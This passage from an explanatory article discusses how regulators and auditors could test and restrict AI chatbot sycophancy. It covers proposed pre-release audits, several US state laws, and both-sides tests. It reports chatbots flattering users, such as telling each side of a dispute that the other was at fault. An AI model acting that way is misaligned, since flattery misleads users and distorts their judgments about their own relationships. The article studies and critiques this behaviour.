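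The *Science* researchers want such testing to be compulsory. They called AI sycophancy an unregulated category of harm and proposed "behavioral" audits before a model's public release to measure how sycophantic it is, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. One of them, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that sycophancy is a safety issue that needs regulation and oversight.

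American states have begun to regulate chatbots, but mostly for reasons other than whether their moral advice is sound. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies the common themes as telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

Some newer laws come closer. California's Senate Bill 1119, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot operators to assess risks to children before release, according to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes early steps towards having independent auditors check safety protocols and legal compliance for the most advanced models, much as accountants check a company's finances. These auditors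 could run a both-sides test, but they wouldn't have to run one to check that a company followed its own protocol.

A legal requirement would have to avoid making one panel's moral opinions binding on every chatbot. Both-sides tests and identity swaps are the best candidates for such a requirement, because a company can fail them without anyone deciding who was right in a quarrel. Regulators could require companies to publish trust scores and follow-up results without setting a pass mark. They would also need to repeat the tests after major updates, since each result applies only to the version tested.

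New York has gone furthest in regulating flattery. A law signed on 28 October 2026 lists "flattery or sycophancy" among 12 prohibited chatbot behaviours involving minors, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Popular AI (2026) notes in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that the law doesn't define where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. A both-sides test could identify some cases. If a chatbot tells each teenager in a dispute that only the other was at fault, it has gone beyond encouragement. The test couldn't show whether a chatbot had praised a teenager's poem too much.
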